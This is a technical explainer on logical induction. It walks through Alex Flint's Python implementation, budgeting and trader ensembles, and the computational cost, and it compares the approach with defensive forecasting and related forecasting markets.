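# Restricted, Approximate and Implemented Versions of Logical Induction

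## A working implementation in Python

Logical induction, also known as Garrabrant induction, is a method from 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement, called a sentence, is true. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell these shares day after day while a separate procedure proves more sentences. A trader exploits the prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome consistent with the proofs so far. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader in a chosen class exploit the prices, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it. In the original theory the class contains all polynomial-time traders, those whose running time on day n grows no faster than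 a fixed power of n.

The published algorithm produces such prices by combining the traders into one weighted ensemble. Each day a step called the market maker searches for prices at which the ensemble can gain no more than a small sum, the tolerance, which shrinks daily so that the total stays bounded. The algorithm is computable but far too slow for practical use, so people have coded small versions of it, changed its rules to make it cheaper, and asked whether trained neural networks do something similar.

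One public program runs the published algorithm from end to end, but only for tiny markets. Alex Flint wrote it to accompany his guide "Logical induction for software engineers". LessWrong's *Logical Induction*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists the guide as being from about 2022 or 2023. The code is in the GitHub repository monasticacademy/logical-induction, and its package page, Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, shows the file layout and the prices from a sample run. Flint put simplicity before efficiency, and the source archive is only about 15 kilobytes.

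A user works with the program through a single function, update. Each call takes an observation (a sentence that the program treats as true from then on) and a trader (a program that issues a new trading strategy at every update), and returns a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence on the market. The observations serve as the deductive process, which in the theory outputs more proved sentences each day, and one update corresponds to one day. The market contains only the sentences that some trader buys or sells and those whose prices some trader looks up, which explains some odd gaps in the sample runs. The code leaves out all other sentences because their prices could not change any trade.

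### Trading formulas and the search for prices

Each trader in this program supplies a formula for the number of shares it would buy at every possible price, with a negative number for a sale. Flint builds these formulas from six parts: a constant, a sum, a product, the larger of two values, a reciprocal, and the price of a sentence at a given update. In the theory, the reciprocal takes the form 1/max(1, x), which prevents division by zero and keeps every formula continuous in the prices. Other operations are combinations of the six. For example, the smaller of a and b is −max(−a, −b).

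To see why the theory requires continuity, suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 0.8 and sell one share at 0.8 or above. It could gain more than 20 cents by buying if the sentence is true, or at least 80 cents by selling if the sentence is false. The trader could therefore gain more than 20 cents at any price, but the market maker has to keep the possible gain under a limit that shrinks every day. A continuous formula that switches from buying to selling must equal zero at some price, and at that price the trader makes no trade and can't gain anything.

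The notebook that accompanies the guide uses a formula of this continuous kind: min(1, max(−1, 8 − 10p)), where p is the price of "Socrates is a man". For each candidate price the program works out the trade and then takes the outcome that suits the trader best. A share bought at p gains 1 − p if the sentence is true, and a share sold at p gains p if it is false. By hand, five prices give:

| Price | Trade | Most the trader can gain |
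|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | buys 1 share | $0.30, if the sentence is true |
| 0.75 | buys 0.5 | $0.125, if true |
| 0.80 | none | nothing |
| 0.85 | sells 0.5 | $0.425, if false |
| 0.90 | sells 1 | $0.90, if false |

The search tries rational prices in turn and stops at the first that keeps this gain within the tolerance. Flint sets the tolerance at one cent for the demonstration, which by the same arithmetic allows any price from about 0.795 to 0.801, and the search returns 4/5. No fraction in that range has a smaller denominator, so a search that tries simple fractions first would find 4/5 first. When the market has several sentences, each candidate is a list of prices, one for each sentence, and the combined gain across all of them must be within the tolerance.

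The formula slopes from 1 down to −1 as the price rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the trader sells at high prices. Flint wrongly describes a trader that buys one share when the price is below 0.8 and none when it is above, with a short slope from 1 down to 0 in between. The error matters because only the selling half of the formula rules out prices above 0.8. A trader that only bought, with demand max(0, min(1, 8 − 10p)), would do nothing at any price from 0.8 to 1, so all of those prices would pass the test and the search could just as well return 1.

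The guide and the code also differ on the tolerance. The guide starts it at $1 and halves it at each update, for a total below $2. The code starts it at 1/2, for a total below $1. Either schedule keeps the trader's lifetime gain bounded, which is all the theory requires. The calculations below use the code's schedule.

### Budgets and the weighted ensemble

With more than one trader, the program has to merge their formulas into one before it can search for prices. It first puts each trader on a budget because, if it simply added the formulas, a trader that loses a dollar a day would cancel out one that gains a dollar a day. Prices could then keep the sum near zero while the second trader kept making money.

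Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* describes the budgeting step in words. A world is an assignment of true and false to sentences, and it is plausible on a given day if it is consistent with everything proved by that day. If on any earlier day the trader's holdings were worth less than −b in some world that was plausible that day, where b is the budget, the step replaces all further trades with zero. Otherwise it scales the day's trade down. In the original theory, the scale factor for a given world is 1/max(1, L/(b + V)), where L is what the day's trade would lose in that world and V is the net value there of the trader's existing holdings. The step applies the smallest factor over all plausible worlds. The form 1/max(1, x) is the guarded reciprocal, one of the six building blocks, so a budgeted formula is still a legal trading formula.

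The guide contains a small trading history that shows the rule at work, though Flint uses it for another purpose. A trader buys 6 shares of "the sky is blue" for $4.20 at the first update and 3.5 more for $3.00 at the second. At the third update the observation arrives that the sky is blue, the shares pay $9.50, and the trader is $2.30 ahead. (After the first purchase the possible outcomes are a loss of $4.20 or a gain of $1.80. The guide prints these two with their signs crossed.)

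With a budget of $5, a copy of the same trader makes the first purchase in full, because it can lose only $4.20. That leaves 80 cents for a second purchase that could lose $3.00, so the copy scales it by a factor of 0.80/3.00, or about 0.27, and buys 0.93 shares instead of 3.5. After that day the original trader's holdings could be worth −$7.20, which breaches the $5 limit, so the copy never trades again. A copy with $4 buys only 5.7 shares at the first update and then stops trading permanently, even though the bet was sound. A copy with $8 makes all the same trades as the original.

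No single budget suits every trader, so the ensemble runs each trader on every budget at once. Flint pictures a grid with a row for each trader and a column for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, with weights that fall off exponentially in both directions. In the original theory, the kth trader on a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b). The grid has infinitely many columns, but a budget larger than anything the trader could have lost so far leaves the trade unchanged, so all the columns beyond that point can be combined into a single term.

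These weights limit the ensemble's total losses to $2, because a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars and the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all traders and budgets is 2. If a trader's winnings grew without limit while its losses stayed bounded, its copies with large enough budgets would share in those winnings in full. The rest of the ensemble could lose at most $2, so the ensemble's gains would also grow without limit. The price search prevents this by keeping the ensemble's gains at or below the sum of the daily tolerances.

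The same weights have a side effect in short runs. The kth trader joins at update k with a total weight of 2^−k, and the tolerance at that update is also 2^−k. A trader that buys one share of a sentence priced at 0 can gain at most one dollar times its weight, which equals the tolerance. The search may therefore accept a price of 0 at the update when such a trader joins, however wrong that price is. At the next update the tolerance is half as large, and the search rejects the same price if no other trader's position offsets the gain.

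### What the sample runs print

Flint shows two runs, one in the guide's notebook and one on the package page. A dash means that the sentence had no price at that update or that the update did not take place.

| Run | Sentence | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Socrates is a man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Socrates | if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky | the sky is blue | 1 | 0 | – |
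| Sky | the sky is blue or the sky is green | 0 | 1 | – |
| Sky | a compound of "the sky is green" and "the world is round" | – | 0 | – |

Several of these prices are absurd as probabilities. In the Socrates run, the user enters the implication at the first update, "Socrates is mortal" at the second and "Socrates is a man" at the third. The implication has a price of 0 at the same update where the user declares it true. "Socrates is a man" still has a price of 0 after the user has entered it as a fact, and "Socrates is mortal" never gets a price.

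Observations affect prices only through the budget factor. Flint notes that the algorithm uses the rules of propositional logic nowhere else. An observation rules out some plausible worlds, which leaves a trader fewer ways to lose, so the trader may place larger bets. The price search does not use the observations and goes through every combination of truth values for the sentences on the market, including combinations that the observations have excluded. So if no trader bets on a sentence, declaring it true does not change its price.

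All three calls in the Socrates run supply the same trader, which trades only the implication and has a threshold of 0.5. At the first update, the ensemble is equivalent to half a copy of this trader. At a price of 0, it buys half a share and can gain at most 50 cents, which equals the tolerance, so 0 passes. At the second update, the ensemble is equivalent to three quarters of a copy and can gain up to 75 cents at that price. The tolerance is now 25 cents, so 0 fails and the price has to change.

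The implication's price probably moves all the way to 1 because the notebook's trader looks up the price of "Socrates is a man" whichever sentence it trades. If the trader's demand depended on the implication's own price, the trader would sell above 0.5 and hold the price near 0.5, just as the earlier formula held its sentence at 0.8. The same lookup would explain why "Socrates is a man" appears in the printout, since no call names it as a sentence to trade and the program gives a price only to sentences that some formula trades or looks up.

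On that reading, a price of 0 for "Socrates is a man" makes the trader buy the implication steadily, and a steady buyer gains nothing only if the price is 1. The reverse pair, with "Socrates is a man" at 1 and the implication at 0, would also pass the test, because the trader would be selling shares for nothing. Which pair the search returned would then depend on the order in which it tried them. The implication's price of 1 is therefore probably an accident of that order, although it looks like something learned from the first observation.

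The notebook already contains a trader that would have corrected the price of "Socrates is a man". Suppose the third call had supplied this trader, which is the 0.8 formula applied to that sentence. The trader's weight of 1/8 would equal the tolerance, so the price could have stayed at 0 for one more update. At the fourth update, this trader, considered alone, could gain more than the tolerance of 1/16 at any price below 0.5. Later updates would move the price towards 0.8 but not to 1, because this trader sells above 0.8.

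To bring the price p of an established fact up to 1, the market needs a trader that buys a share of it at any price. Such a trader cannot lose money once the fact has been observed, so its budget never limits its purchases. If it is the kth trader to join, and no other trader takes the opposite side, the search at update n has to keep 1 − p within 2^−(n−k), which puts the price within a thousandth of 1 ten updates after the trader joins. The theory's full list of traders includes programs that work out which sentences the deductive process has proved and buy those. Flint's program includes such a trader only if the user writes it.

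The first pair of prices in the sky run breaks an elementary rule of probability. "The sky is blue" is priced at 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at 0, although the second sentence is true whenever the first is. The missing trader here compares the two prices. It buys min(1, max(0, 10 × (price of "blue" − price of "blue or green"))) shares of the disjunction and sells the same number of shares of "blue". At the printed prices, it collects $1 for the share it sells and pays nothing for the share it buys. It keeps that dollar if the sky is blue, because the two payouts cancel, and if the sky is neither color, because neither share pays out. If the sky is green, it receives a second dollar. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets placed at one time that makes a profit whatever the facts are.

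The search would have caught it immediately, because the trader can gain up to $2 per unit of weight, twice the tolerance on the day it joins. Only one trader is in the market at the first update, so the trader that Flint's example script supplies there cannot be this one.

Every price in both runs is 0 or 1, again because there are so few traders. A trader gains nothing by buying at 1, selling at 0, or not trading. With one or two traders, some combination of zeros and ones usually limits them to these options, and a search that tries the simplest numbers first finds it before reaching fractions. A price of 1 in such a run may therefore mean only that a trader is buying.

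None of this is a bug in the algorithm. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader in the class exploit the prices over an endless sequence of updates. A logical inductor whose prices are replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days is still a logical inductor, so two or three updates can't show whether the algorithm meets the criterion. They can show that the parts fit together and run, as Flint's examples do.

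### The cost of ten sentences

Flint traces the slowness to three quantities that grow exponentially with the number of sentences: the number of price lists the search may have to try, the number of true-or-false combinations it has to check for each list, and the length of the budgeted formula. The formula gets longer because the budgeting step pastes in more copies of the trader's original formula as the number of worlds grows.

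He calls the algorithm "at least thrice-exponential in the number of sentences". The three factors he describes multiply one another, so their product is an ordinary exponential with a very large base, not a tower of exponentials. The following figures are calculated, not measured, and assume a grid of hundredths (101 possible prices for each sentence) and a machine that makes a billion checks a second.

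| Sentences | Price lists | Worlds for each list | Total checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 4 | about 41,000 | under a millisecond |
| 4 | about 104 million | 16 | about 1.7 billion | about 2 seconds |
| 6 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 64 | about 6.8 × 10^13 | 19 hours |
| 8 | about 1.1 × 10^16 | 256 | about 2.8 × 10^18 | 88 years |
| 10 | about 1.1 × 10^20 | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 million years |

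Each further sentence multiplies the work by 202. The table also counts each check as a single operation, but each check evaluates the whole ensemble formula. If the budgeting step inserts one copy of a trader's formula for each world, ten sentences multiply the work by another factor of up to 1,024, and the table's last line rises from millions of years to billions.

The amount of computation also grows over time, and Flint counts this growth separately. The tolerance halves at every update, so the search may need a grid twice as fine each time, which for ten sentences means about 1,024 times as many price lists. The table uses a grid of hundredths, which roughly matches the tolerance at the seventh update, so its figures apply to an early day of the market.

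These figures assume the search covers the whole grid, but the program stops at the first list that passes. The sky and Socrates runs are feasible because lists of zeros and ones pass. A richer set of traders makes the prices more sensible but also rules out these easy lists, so more useful runs take longer.

### What the user has to supply

Even with this much computation, the program omits one part of the published algorithm. That algorithm enumerates all possible trading programs and adds one to the market each day, so every polynomial-time trader eventually takes part. Flint instead has the user supply the next trader to the update function. He explains that a real enumeration would make any testing impractical, and that he put the most interesting traders first in his own tests. This choice is reasonable because most short programs are useless as traders, and a market that had to wait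 for a sensible one would reach the computationally infeasible rows of the table long before it priced anything well.

The user's list of traders affects what a run can establish. The Socrates run supplies the same trader three times, and the three copies add up to seven eighths of a single trader, so they add no new constraint on the prices after the first call. The list also determines which sentences get prices, since the program prices only those the traders use. Given an endless enumeration of every trading program, the function would reproduce the published algorithm with all its guarantees, but with no prospect of a useful answer. When the user supplies only a few traders, the prices are constrained by those traders alone.

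Flint's program seems to be the only public implementation that runs. Brief searches of the web and of research preprints turned up no others, though they could easily have missed a student project or an unadvertised repository.

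## Pricing one sentence at a time

The published algorithm spends much of its computation on setting all of a day's prices together. A trader's demand for one sentence may depend on the price of any other, so the market maker can't set one price independently of the rest, and Flint's program has to try whole lists of prices on a grid. The search becomes easy if the market maker fixes each sentence's price before moving on to the next.

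Let d(p) be the traders' combined demand at price p. If the traders still buy at a price of 1, the market maker sets the price at 1, and if they still sell at 0, it sets the price at 0, since neither trade can make a profit. Otherwise demand is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if d is continuous, it is zero at some price in between.

Bisection finds such a price. The program evaluates demand at the midpoint of the range, keeps the upper half if demand there is positive and the lower half if it is negative, and repeats. The remaining range always contains a price at which demand is zero, and its width halves at every step.

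### Two traders with different opinions

Suppose one trader has demand 8 − 10p and another has demand 3 − 10p, and each can buy or sell at most one share. The first (the 0.8 trader) buys when the price is below 0.8 and sells when it is above, and the second (the 0.3 trader) does the same around 0.3. The last two columns of the table give their combined demand, first with half the weight on each trader and then with 2/3 on the 0.8 trader.

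| Price | 0.8 trader | 0.3 trader | Equal weights | Weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

With equal weights, one trader buys exactly what the other sells at every price from 0.4 to 0.7, so all of those prices clear the market. The price returned depends on how the code handles zero demand. A bisection that stops when demand is zero returns 0.5, its first midpoint. One that treats zero demand like negative demand searches lower prices and ends near 0.4.

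Unequal weights remove the ambiguity. In the published ensemble, each trader has twice the weight of the next one to join, so two consecutive traders alone in the market have weights 2/3 and 1/3. If the 0.8 trader has the larger weight, the price is 0.75, where that trader buys half a share, before weighting, for every share the 0.3 trader sells. The price changes sharply when the weights are nearly equal, from about 0.40 with 49% of the weight on the 0.8 trader to about 0.70 with 51%.

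The number of halvings depends on the tolerance and on how steeply demand changes with price. The traders can gain at most $1 per share, so their gain stays within the tolerance τ if they trade no more than τ shares. If demand changes by at most L shares when the price moves by $1, any price within τ/L of a clearing price is good enough, and k halvings reach one as soon as 2^k is at least L/τ. Doubling L adds one halving. In the example L is 10, so a tolerance of one cent takes ten halvings. When the tolerance at update n is 2^−n, as in Flint's code, the count is n + 4. At update 20 that means 24 halvings, while a grid of the same fineness has about ten million prices.

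If ten sentences are priced in turn, each could be given a tenth of the one-cent tolerance. At the same steepness, each sentence then needs 14 halvings, so all ten need 140 evaluations of demand, whereas the joint search on a grid of hundredths had about 10^20 price lists to go through. Pricing in turn does not reduce the work of the budgeting step, which still has to value each trader's holdings in up to 1,024 worlds in every evaluation.

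### Defensive forecasting

The same method existed for ordinary events eleven years before logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game with three players. In each round Skeptic, a gambler, announces a continuous demand function S(p). Forecaster then announces a probability p, and Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p), the gain on S(p) shares bought at price p. Their main theorem is that Forecaster can keep this capital from growing, whatever the outcomes. The proof uses the three-case rule above. Forecaster chooses a p where demand is zero if there is one, and otherwise chooses 1 if demand is always positive and 0 if it is always negative.

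Skeptic's strategy serves as a statistical test. If a strategy makes Skeptic rich whenever forecasts have a certain bias, then forecasts that never let Skeptic get rich from it are free of that bias. To get forecasts with a desired property, one writes down a strategy that makes Skeptic rich when the property fails, then sets prices that keep Skeptic from getting rich.

The rule can make unreasonable forecasts when the test is weak. Against a gambler that always buys, it gives a probability of 1 in every round. Against one that checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, it gives only zeros and ones, even though the sum of its errors never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The zeros and ones in Flint's sample runs have the same cause.

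Vovk and colleagues get more sensible forecasts by testing calibration, which means that events forecast at about 30% happen about 30% of the time. Their K29 algorithm uses the demand function

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over past rounds and the weight K is large when the old forecast pᵢ was close to p. If past forecasts near p were too low, demand at p is positive and the search moves to a higher price. In their experiment ten bisection steps per forecast were enough. On 1,000 random bits the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. When 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones followed, K29 moved down fairly quickly after the first change, and on the way back up it hesitated around 0.5.

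The continuity requirement also answers an old objection to calibration. Philip Dawid described a sequence in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong in a predictable direction. The defensive forecasts for this sequence approach 0.5, where a gambler whose bets vary continuously with the forecast must bet almost the same way just below 0.5 as just above it. If the gambler can use a sharp cutoff, the forecaster has to randomize. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the randomized case from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's bets, and shows that randomizing between at most two forecasts is enough for a yes-or-no event.

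### Error bounds and running times

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) quantifies what the method achieves. The tutorial uses one subroutine almost throughout, which they call anticorrelation search. It predicts 1 if S(1) ≥ 0, predicts 0 if S(0) ≤ 0, and otherwise bisects.

The program computes the demand function S(p) from a list of features, which are numbers that describe the current situation and the candidate forecast p. After each round it multiplies the forecast's error, y − p, by the features and adds the result to a running total. S(p) is the inner product of the current round's features with that total, so it is positive if forecasts in similar situations have been too low.

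The search makes S(p)(y − p) zero or negative for both outcomes. That product appears in the cross term of the new total's square, so the total's squared length grows by at most M² per round, where M is the greatest length the feature list can have. After T rounds the total is at most M√T long, and the average error on the features is at most M/√T. With M = 1 and 10,000 forecasts, this bound is one percent. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes.

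With d features, each forecast takes time roughly proportional to d, and a search to accuracy ε needs about log(1/ε) evaluations of S. A kernel such as K29's can represent infinitely many features, but each evaluation then has to go through all past rounds, so forecasts get slower as the history grows.

Perdomo and Recht acknowledge that such a guarantee can mean little. With a single constant feature, and with ties going to 0, the algorithm repeats the previous outcome, yet its average forecast is within 1/T of the average outcome. That bound is within a factor of two of the best any method can achieve.

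A variant of the algorithm competes with N experts, each of which supplies a probability in every round. Over T rounds, the variant's average squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most log(N)/(2T), and its average logarithmic loss exceeds the best expert's by at most log(N)/T. With 1,000 experts and 1,000 rounds, these bounds are about 0.0035 and 0.0069. They still hold if the experts see the forecast and revise their own in response, as a trader responds to today's price.

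For logarithmic loss, the search is unnecessary because the clearing price is the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by the probability each expert assigned to the outcomes so far. Bayes' rule gives the same price when the experts start with equal weights.

### How much of logical induction was already there

A commenter on Mark Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* (dated June 2021 in the LessWrong index) calls defensive forecasting a historical precursor of logical induction. This is right for the pricing step. Both methods treat a probability as a price, require demand to be continuous, and choose a price at which the gamblers can't gain. Vovk and colleagues also mix many gambling strategies into one before pricing against it, as logical induction does with its trader ensemble.

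The idea is older still. *Predictions as statements and decisions* connects defensive forecasting to an earlier lemma by Levin about tests of randomness, and credits Takemura with a game version in 2004. *Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper that introduced the theory, doesn't mention defensive forecasting in its related work section, but it credits Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) with the similar idea of using a prediction market as a learning algorithm.

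The 2005 paper does not, however, discuss unproved sentences. Its method prices one event per round and receives the outcome before the next round begins. Logical induction has to price many sentences whose truth values constrain one another, and to evaluate a trader's holdings while most of those sentences are still unsettled. Logical induction also lists all polynomial-time traders, so its guarantees cover patterns that nobody specified as tests.

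### Kosoy's forecaster and its gamblers

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the market idea to sequences of observations instead of logic. The forecaster assigns probabilities to the entire infinite future, and gamblers may bet on any part of it. Kosoy had already proposed generalizing the theory beyond sentences in a January 2017 forum post, *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*.

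Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of gamblers, there is a single forecaster against which every gambler with bounded possible losses also has bounded possible winnings. The proof has the same parts as the logical induction algorithm. It scales each gambler's bets to a budget by the same formula, mixes all gamblers and budgets with weights that keep the total possible loss bounded (by π⁴/36, or about $2.71 if budgets are in dollars), and then finds a forecast against which the mixture cannot win. The weights fall off as powers of the gambler's position in the list and the budget, rather than exponentially as in the original theory, so exponential weights are not essential.

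Kosoy uses the list of gamblers to prove a result about incomplete models. An incomplete model describes some features of the data and leaves the rest open, for example "every second bit repeats the bit before it". Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy assigns gamblers to each model in a countable list, and these gamblers profit if the model is true and the forecasts depart from it. The forecasts therefore converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the data satisfy, even if an adversary chooses the bits that the model leaves open.

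None of this reduces the computation that forecasting requires. A fixed-point theorem in an infinite-dimensional space guarantees that the unwinnable forecast exists, but Kosoy explicitly leaves computational complexity aside. The result also has no rate of convergence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) supplies an error bound for a narrower class of models, those with computable upper and lower limits on probabilities, but its predictor relies on an idealized oracle.

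### Late proofs and shared budgets

In the forecasting game, every outcome arrives before the next forecast. A proof may take years, and a sentence that the axioms don't settle never gets one. The limit on the gamblers' gains still holds, because the price leaves them nothing to gain under either outcome, whenever it arrives. But the delay makes it harder to learn from past errors, since y − p can't be computed until y is known.

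Delayed outcomes weaken Perdomo and Recht's bound. If every outcome arrives D rounds late, the running total lacks its latest D terms, and each missing term can add up to 2M² to the squared length per round. The average error is then at most M√((2D + 1)/T). With M = 1, 10,000 forecasts and a delay of 50 rounds, the bound is about ten percent, compared with one percent without the delay. If the delay grows in proportion to T, the bound does not approach zero.

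Random delays can be harmless in other betting schemes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which bets on a system's mistakes to monitor it, keeps its guarantee when labels arrive late, as long as the delays don't depend on the outcomes. Proofs don't meet this condition. If a claim about all even numbers is false, a simple search may find a counterexample within minutes, but if it is true, a proof may take decades. The claims settled early are therefore a biased sample.

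Kosoy deals with slow settlement by having certain gamblers place a new bet only when the gap between the best and worst possible totals of their earlier bets is at most 1. Every observation eventually arrives in Kosoy's setting, so the gap always closes. Under this rule, a gambler that bet on undecidable sentences might never bet again. Logical induction avoids the wait by counting possible gains in every plausible world. A trader can also profit without any proof by buying a sentence at a low price and selling it later at a higher one.

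Open positions make budgets harder to manage. Suppose sentence A costs 60 cents every day and its negation, not-A, costs 30 cents. A trader that buys one share of each daily spends 90 cents on a pair that must pay out $1. On a shared budget, it can continue forever, because each pair adds 10 cents to its holdings in every plausible world.

Giving each sentence its own account would take less computation, since the program would never have to work through combinations of truth values. But with $5 in each account, the A account could have lost $4.80 after eight days, so the program cuts the ninth purchase to a third of a share and then stops trading in A. The not-A account stops in the same way after 17 days. The 90-cent price can then last forever, because the trader that should have corrected it can no longer trade. Related sentences therefore have to share a budget, so the program again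 has to work through an exponentially long list of worlds.

Even a shared budget has a flaw if the program applies it after each sentence. A trader that buys ten pairs of A and not-A shares in one day first risks $6 on A. Its copy with a $5 budget buys 8.3 shares of A and stops before buying the not-A shares that would make the position safe. Copies with larger budgets complete the purchase, so the flaw does no lasting damage as long as the amount the trader risks between the two halves of a trade has a limit.

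### A sentence and its negation

In the original theory, a trading strategy responds to all of the day's prices (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). If the market maker prices A before not-A, demand for A can't depend on that day's price of not-A, and only the trade in not-A can respond to both prices.

To see the drawback, suppose the two traders from the earlier example set the price of A at p = 0.75. Another trader, whose demand for not-A at price q is 6 − 10q, would on its own set the price of not-A at 0.60, and the two prices would add up to 1.35. Now suppose a pair trader, with demand 10(1 − p − q) and twice the weight of the not-A trader, trades against such gaps. Both demands are again limited to one share either way. The price of not-A drops to 0.30, where the pair trader sells half a share.

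The prices now add up to 1.05, which is much better, but the pair trader has had to take a risk. It gains 15 cents if A is true and loses 35 cents if A is false. If it had also sold half a share of A at 0.75, it would have gained 2.5 cents in both cases. It couldn't do so because the gap could not be detected until trading in A was over.

The same split holds in general. Let x be the number of shares of not-A that the pair trader buys, and let y be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Its gain is

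x(1 − p − q) + x(p − y).

The first term is the safe profit that trading both sentences would have made. It is never negative, because x has the same sign as 1 − p − q. The second term is a bet that the price of A is right. In the original market, the trader cancels this term by also buying x shares of A. To do the same in the sequential market, it would have to know x in advance.

The prices of any one sentence and its negation are still coherent in the limit. Each price converges, because a trader could exploit a price that kept oscillating by buying the sentence below one level and selling it above a higher one, and this takes only that sentence's own price. Suppose the two limits added up to less than 1, say 0.9. From some day on, the pair would always cost less than 95 cents, and a trader that bought one of each every day from then on would gain at least 5 cents a day in every plausible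 world, without looking at the current day's prices. If the limits added up to more than 1, a trader that sold one of each every day would gain in the same way. Either trader would exploit the market, so the limits must add up to 1. The argument requires a shared budget and a trader class that contains these simple traders.

Sequential pricing gives a weaker guarantee for new sentences. In the original theory, if an efficient program lists a new pair, A and not-A, every day, the prices of each day's pair eventually add up to nearly 1 on the day it is listed. With sequential pricing, a trader can enforce this only when it can predict whether the sum will be above or below 1. If the prices always added up to 1.1, the trader would sell both sentences every day and make 10 cents on each pair. If they added up to 1.1 on some days and 0.9 on others, in a pattern that no trader in the class could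 predict, it would have to choose its position in A without knowing which sum to expect. It could still bet on not-A alone, but until the proofs arrive there are plausible worlds in which every one of those bets loses, so its budget would run out.

A trader with enough computing time might simulate the market maker and work out the price of not-A in advance. This may not help, because a strategy that depends on such a price need not be continuous. A small shift in demand can make a clearing price jump, as the example with nearly equal weights showed.

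A simple repair for a single pair is to use one price p for A, set not-A at 1 − p, and count each purchase of not-A as a sale of A. Suppose the trader that buys not-A has as much weight as the two A traders together. Its purchases lower the price of A from 0.75 to about 0.43, which puts not-A at about 0.57. The market maker is still searching for one number, so bisection works, and the two prices add up to 1 every day. But the search has to include both demands. If the market maker priced A alone and then set not-A at 0.25, the trader with demand 6 − 10q could buy not-A at too low a price, and nothing would limit its gains.

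*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* gives the general form of this repair. Each forecast is a list of numbers that is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, and the paper proves that some such forecast keeps the gambler's capital from growing. For a sentence and its negation, the weighted averages form a line segment. For A, B and "A and B", they fill a solid with four corners, one for each combination of truth values of A and B, so there is no single range to cut in half. With n independent sentences and all their compounds, the number of corners is 2^n.

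*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) may offer a faster method for such cases. The method handles outcomes with many components in time nearly proportional to the number of observations, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T. But its guarantee applies to outcomes that the forecaster observes. A market in unproved sentences would also have to limit what traders can gain in worlds that no proof has yet ruled out.

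## Markets rebuilt with simpler or different rules

The original algorithm uses logic only in the budgeting step, where it goes through every plausible world. A market that enforced logic another way might not need to go through these worlds.

### Three ways to tie a sentence to its negation

Suppose S costs 60 cents and not-S costs 55 cents. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.15 and will owe $1, since exactly one of the two sentences is true. The trader is certain to make 15 cents, but the market's rules determine how much money it needs before it may make the trade.

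In the published algorithm, it needs none. The trade gains 15 cents in every plausible world, so the budgeting step does not scale it down, and a trader with a budget of $1 could sell a thousand pairs. With a weight of 1/8 in the ensemble, that trader would gain $18.75, far above any tolerance, so the price search has to reject prices of 0.60 and 0.55.

An abridged early draft of *Logical Induction*, dated August 6, 2016, also checks budgets over all plausible worlds. It gives each trader a single account with a loss limit of $1, while the published version gives each trader an account for every whole-dollar limit. A trader that might lose $7 would hit the $1 limit, but the full list of traders also contains a copy that makes every trade at a seventh of the size, and this copy exploits the market if the original does. Flint's program couldn't use this simplification, because the user's short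 list of traders may not include the smaller copy.

Abram Demski, whose work on logical uncertainty the draft cites, recalls another early version that had no list of worlds. In that version, a trader that owned a share of S and a share of not-S could exchange both with the market maker for $1. In Demski's example the prices are 50 and 45 cents, so a fifth of a share of each costs 19 cents and brings in 20. To correct prices that add up to more than $1, the exchange also has to work in reverse. If the prices add up to $1.15, the trader pays the market maker $1 for a share of each sentence and sells the two for $1.15. The trader gets its money back the same day, so one with only 10 cents could do a tenth of the trade and start the next day with 11.5 cents.

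Such a market needs similar exchanges for "and" and "or". In a comment on *Market Logic II*, a later post by Demski, a reader suggests one based on the rule that the probabilities of A and B have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B". A trader could then swap one share each of A and B for one share each of "A and B" and "A or B". If A costs 45 cents, B 35, "A and B" 20 and "A or B" 70, the trader buys the first two for 80 cents, swaps them and sells the result for 90. The market maker only has to check that the rules allow each swap, which is quick. But traders with complicated holdings may have to find a long chain of swaps, so part of the work moves from the market maker to them.

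Demski's own market, which he began to describe in November 2025, is stricter. A trader that sells a share it doesn't own must keep $1 in hand, the most it could cost to buy the share back. In the 15-cent trade it must keep $2. The sales bring in $1.15, and the other 85 cents are the trader's own money, which stays locked up until a proof arrives or the trader buys the shares back.

The table shows how much of the trader's money each rule ties up, first in this trade and then in a mirror case from the August draft, where the trader buys one share of each at 40 cents apiece.

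| Rule | Sell both at 0.60 and 0.55 | Buy both at 0.40 | What the market maker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible worlds | nothing | nothing | up to 2^n combinations of truth values for n sentences |
| Exchange for $1 | nothing after the exchange | nothing after the exchange | whether the rules allow the swap |
| Full collateral | $0.85 | $0.80 | the trader's cash |

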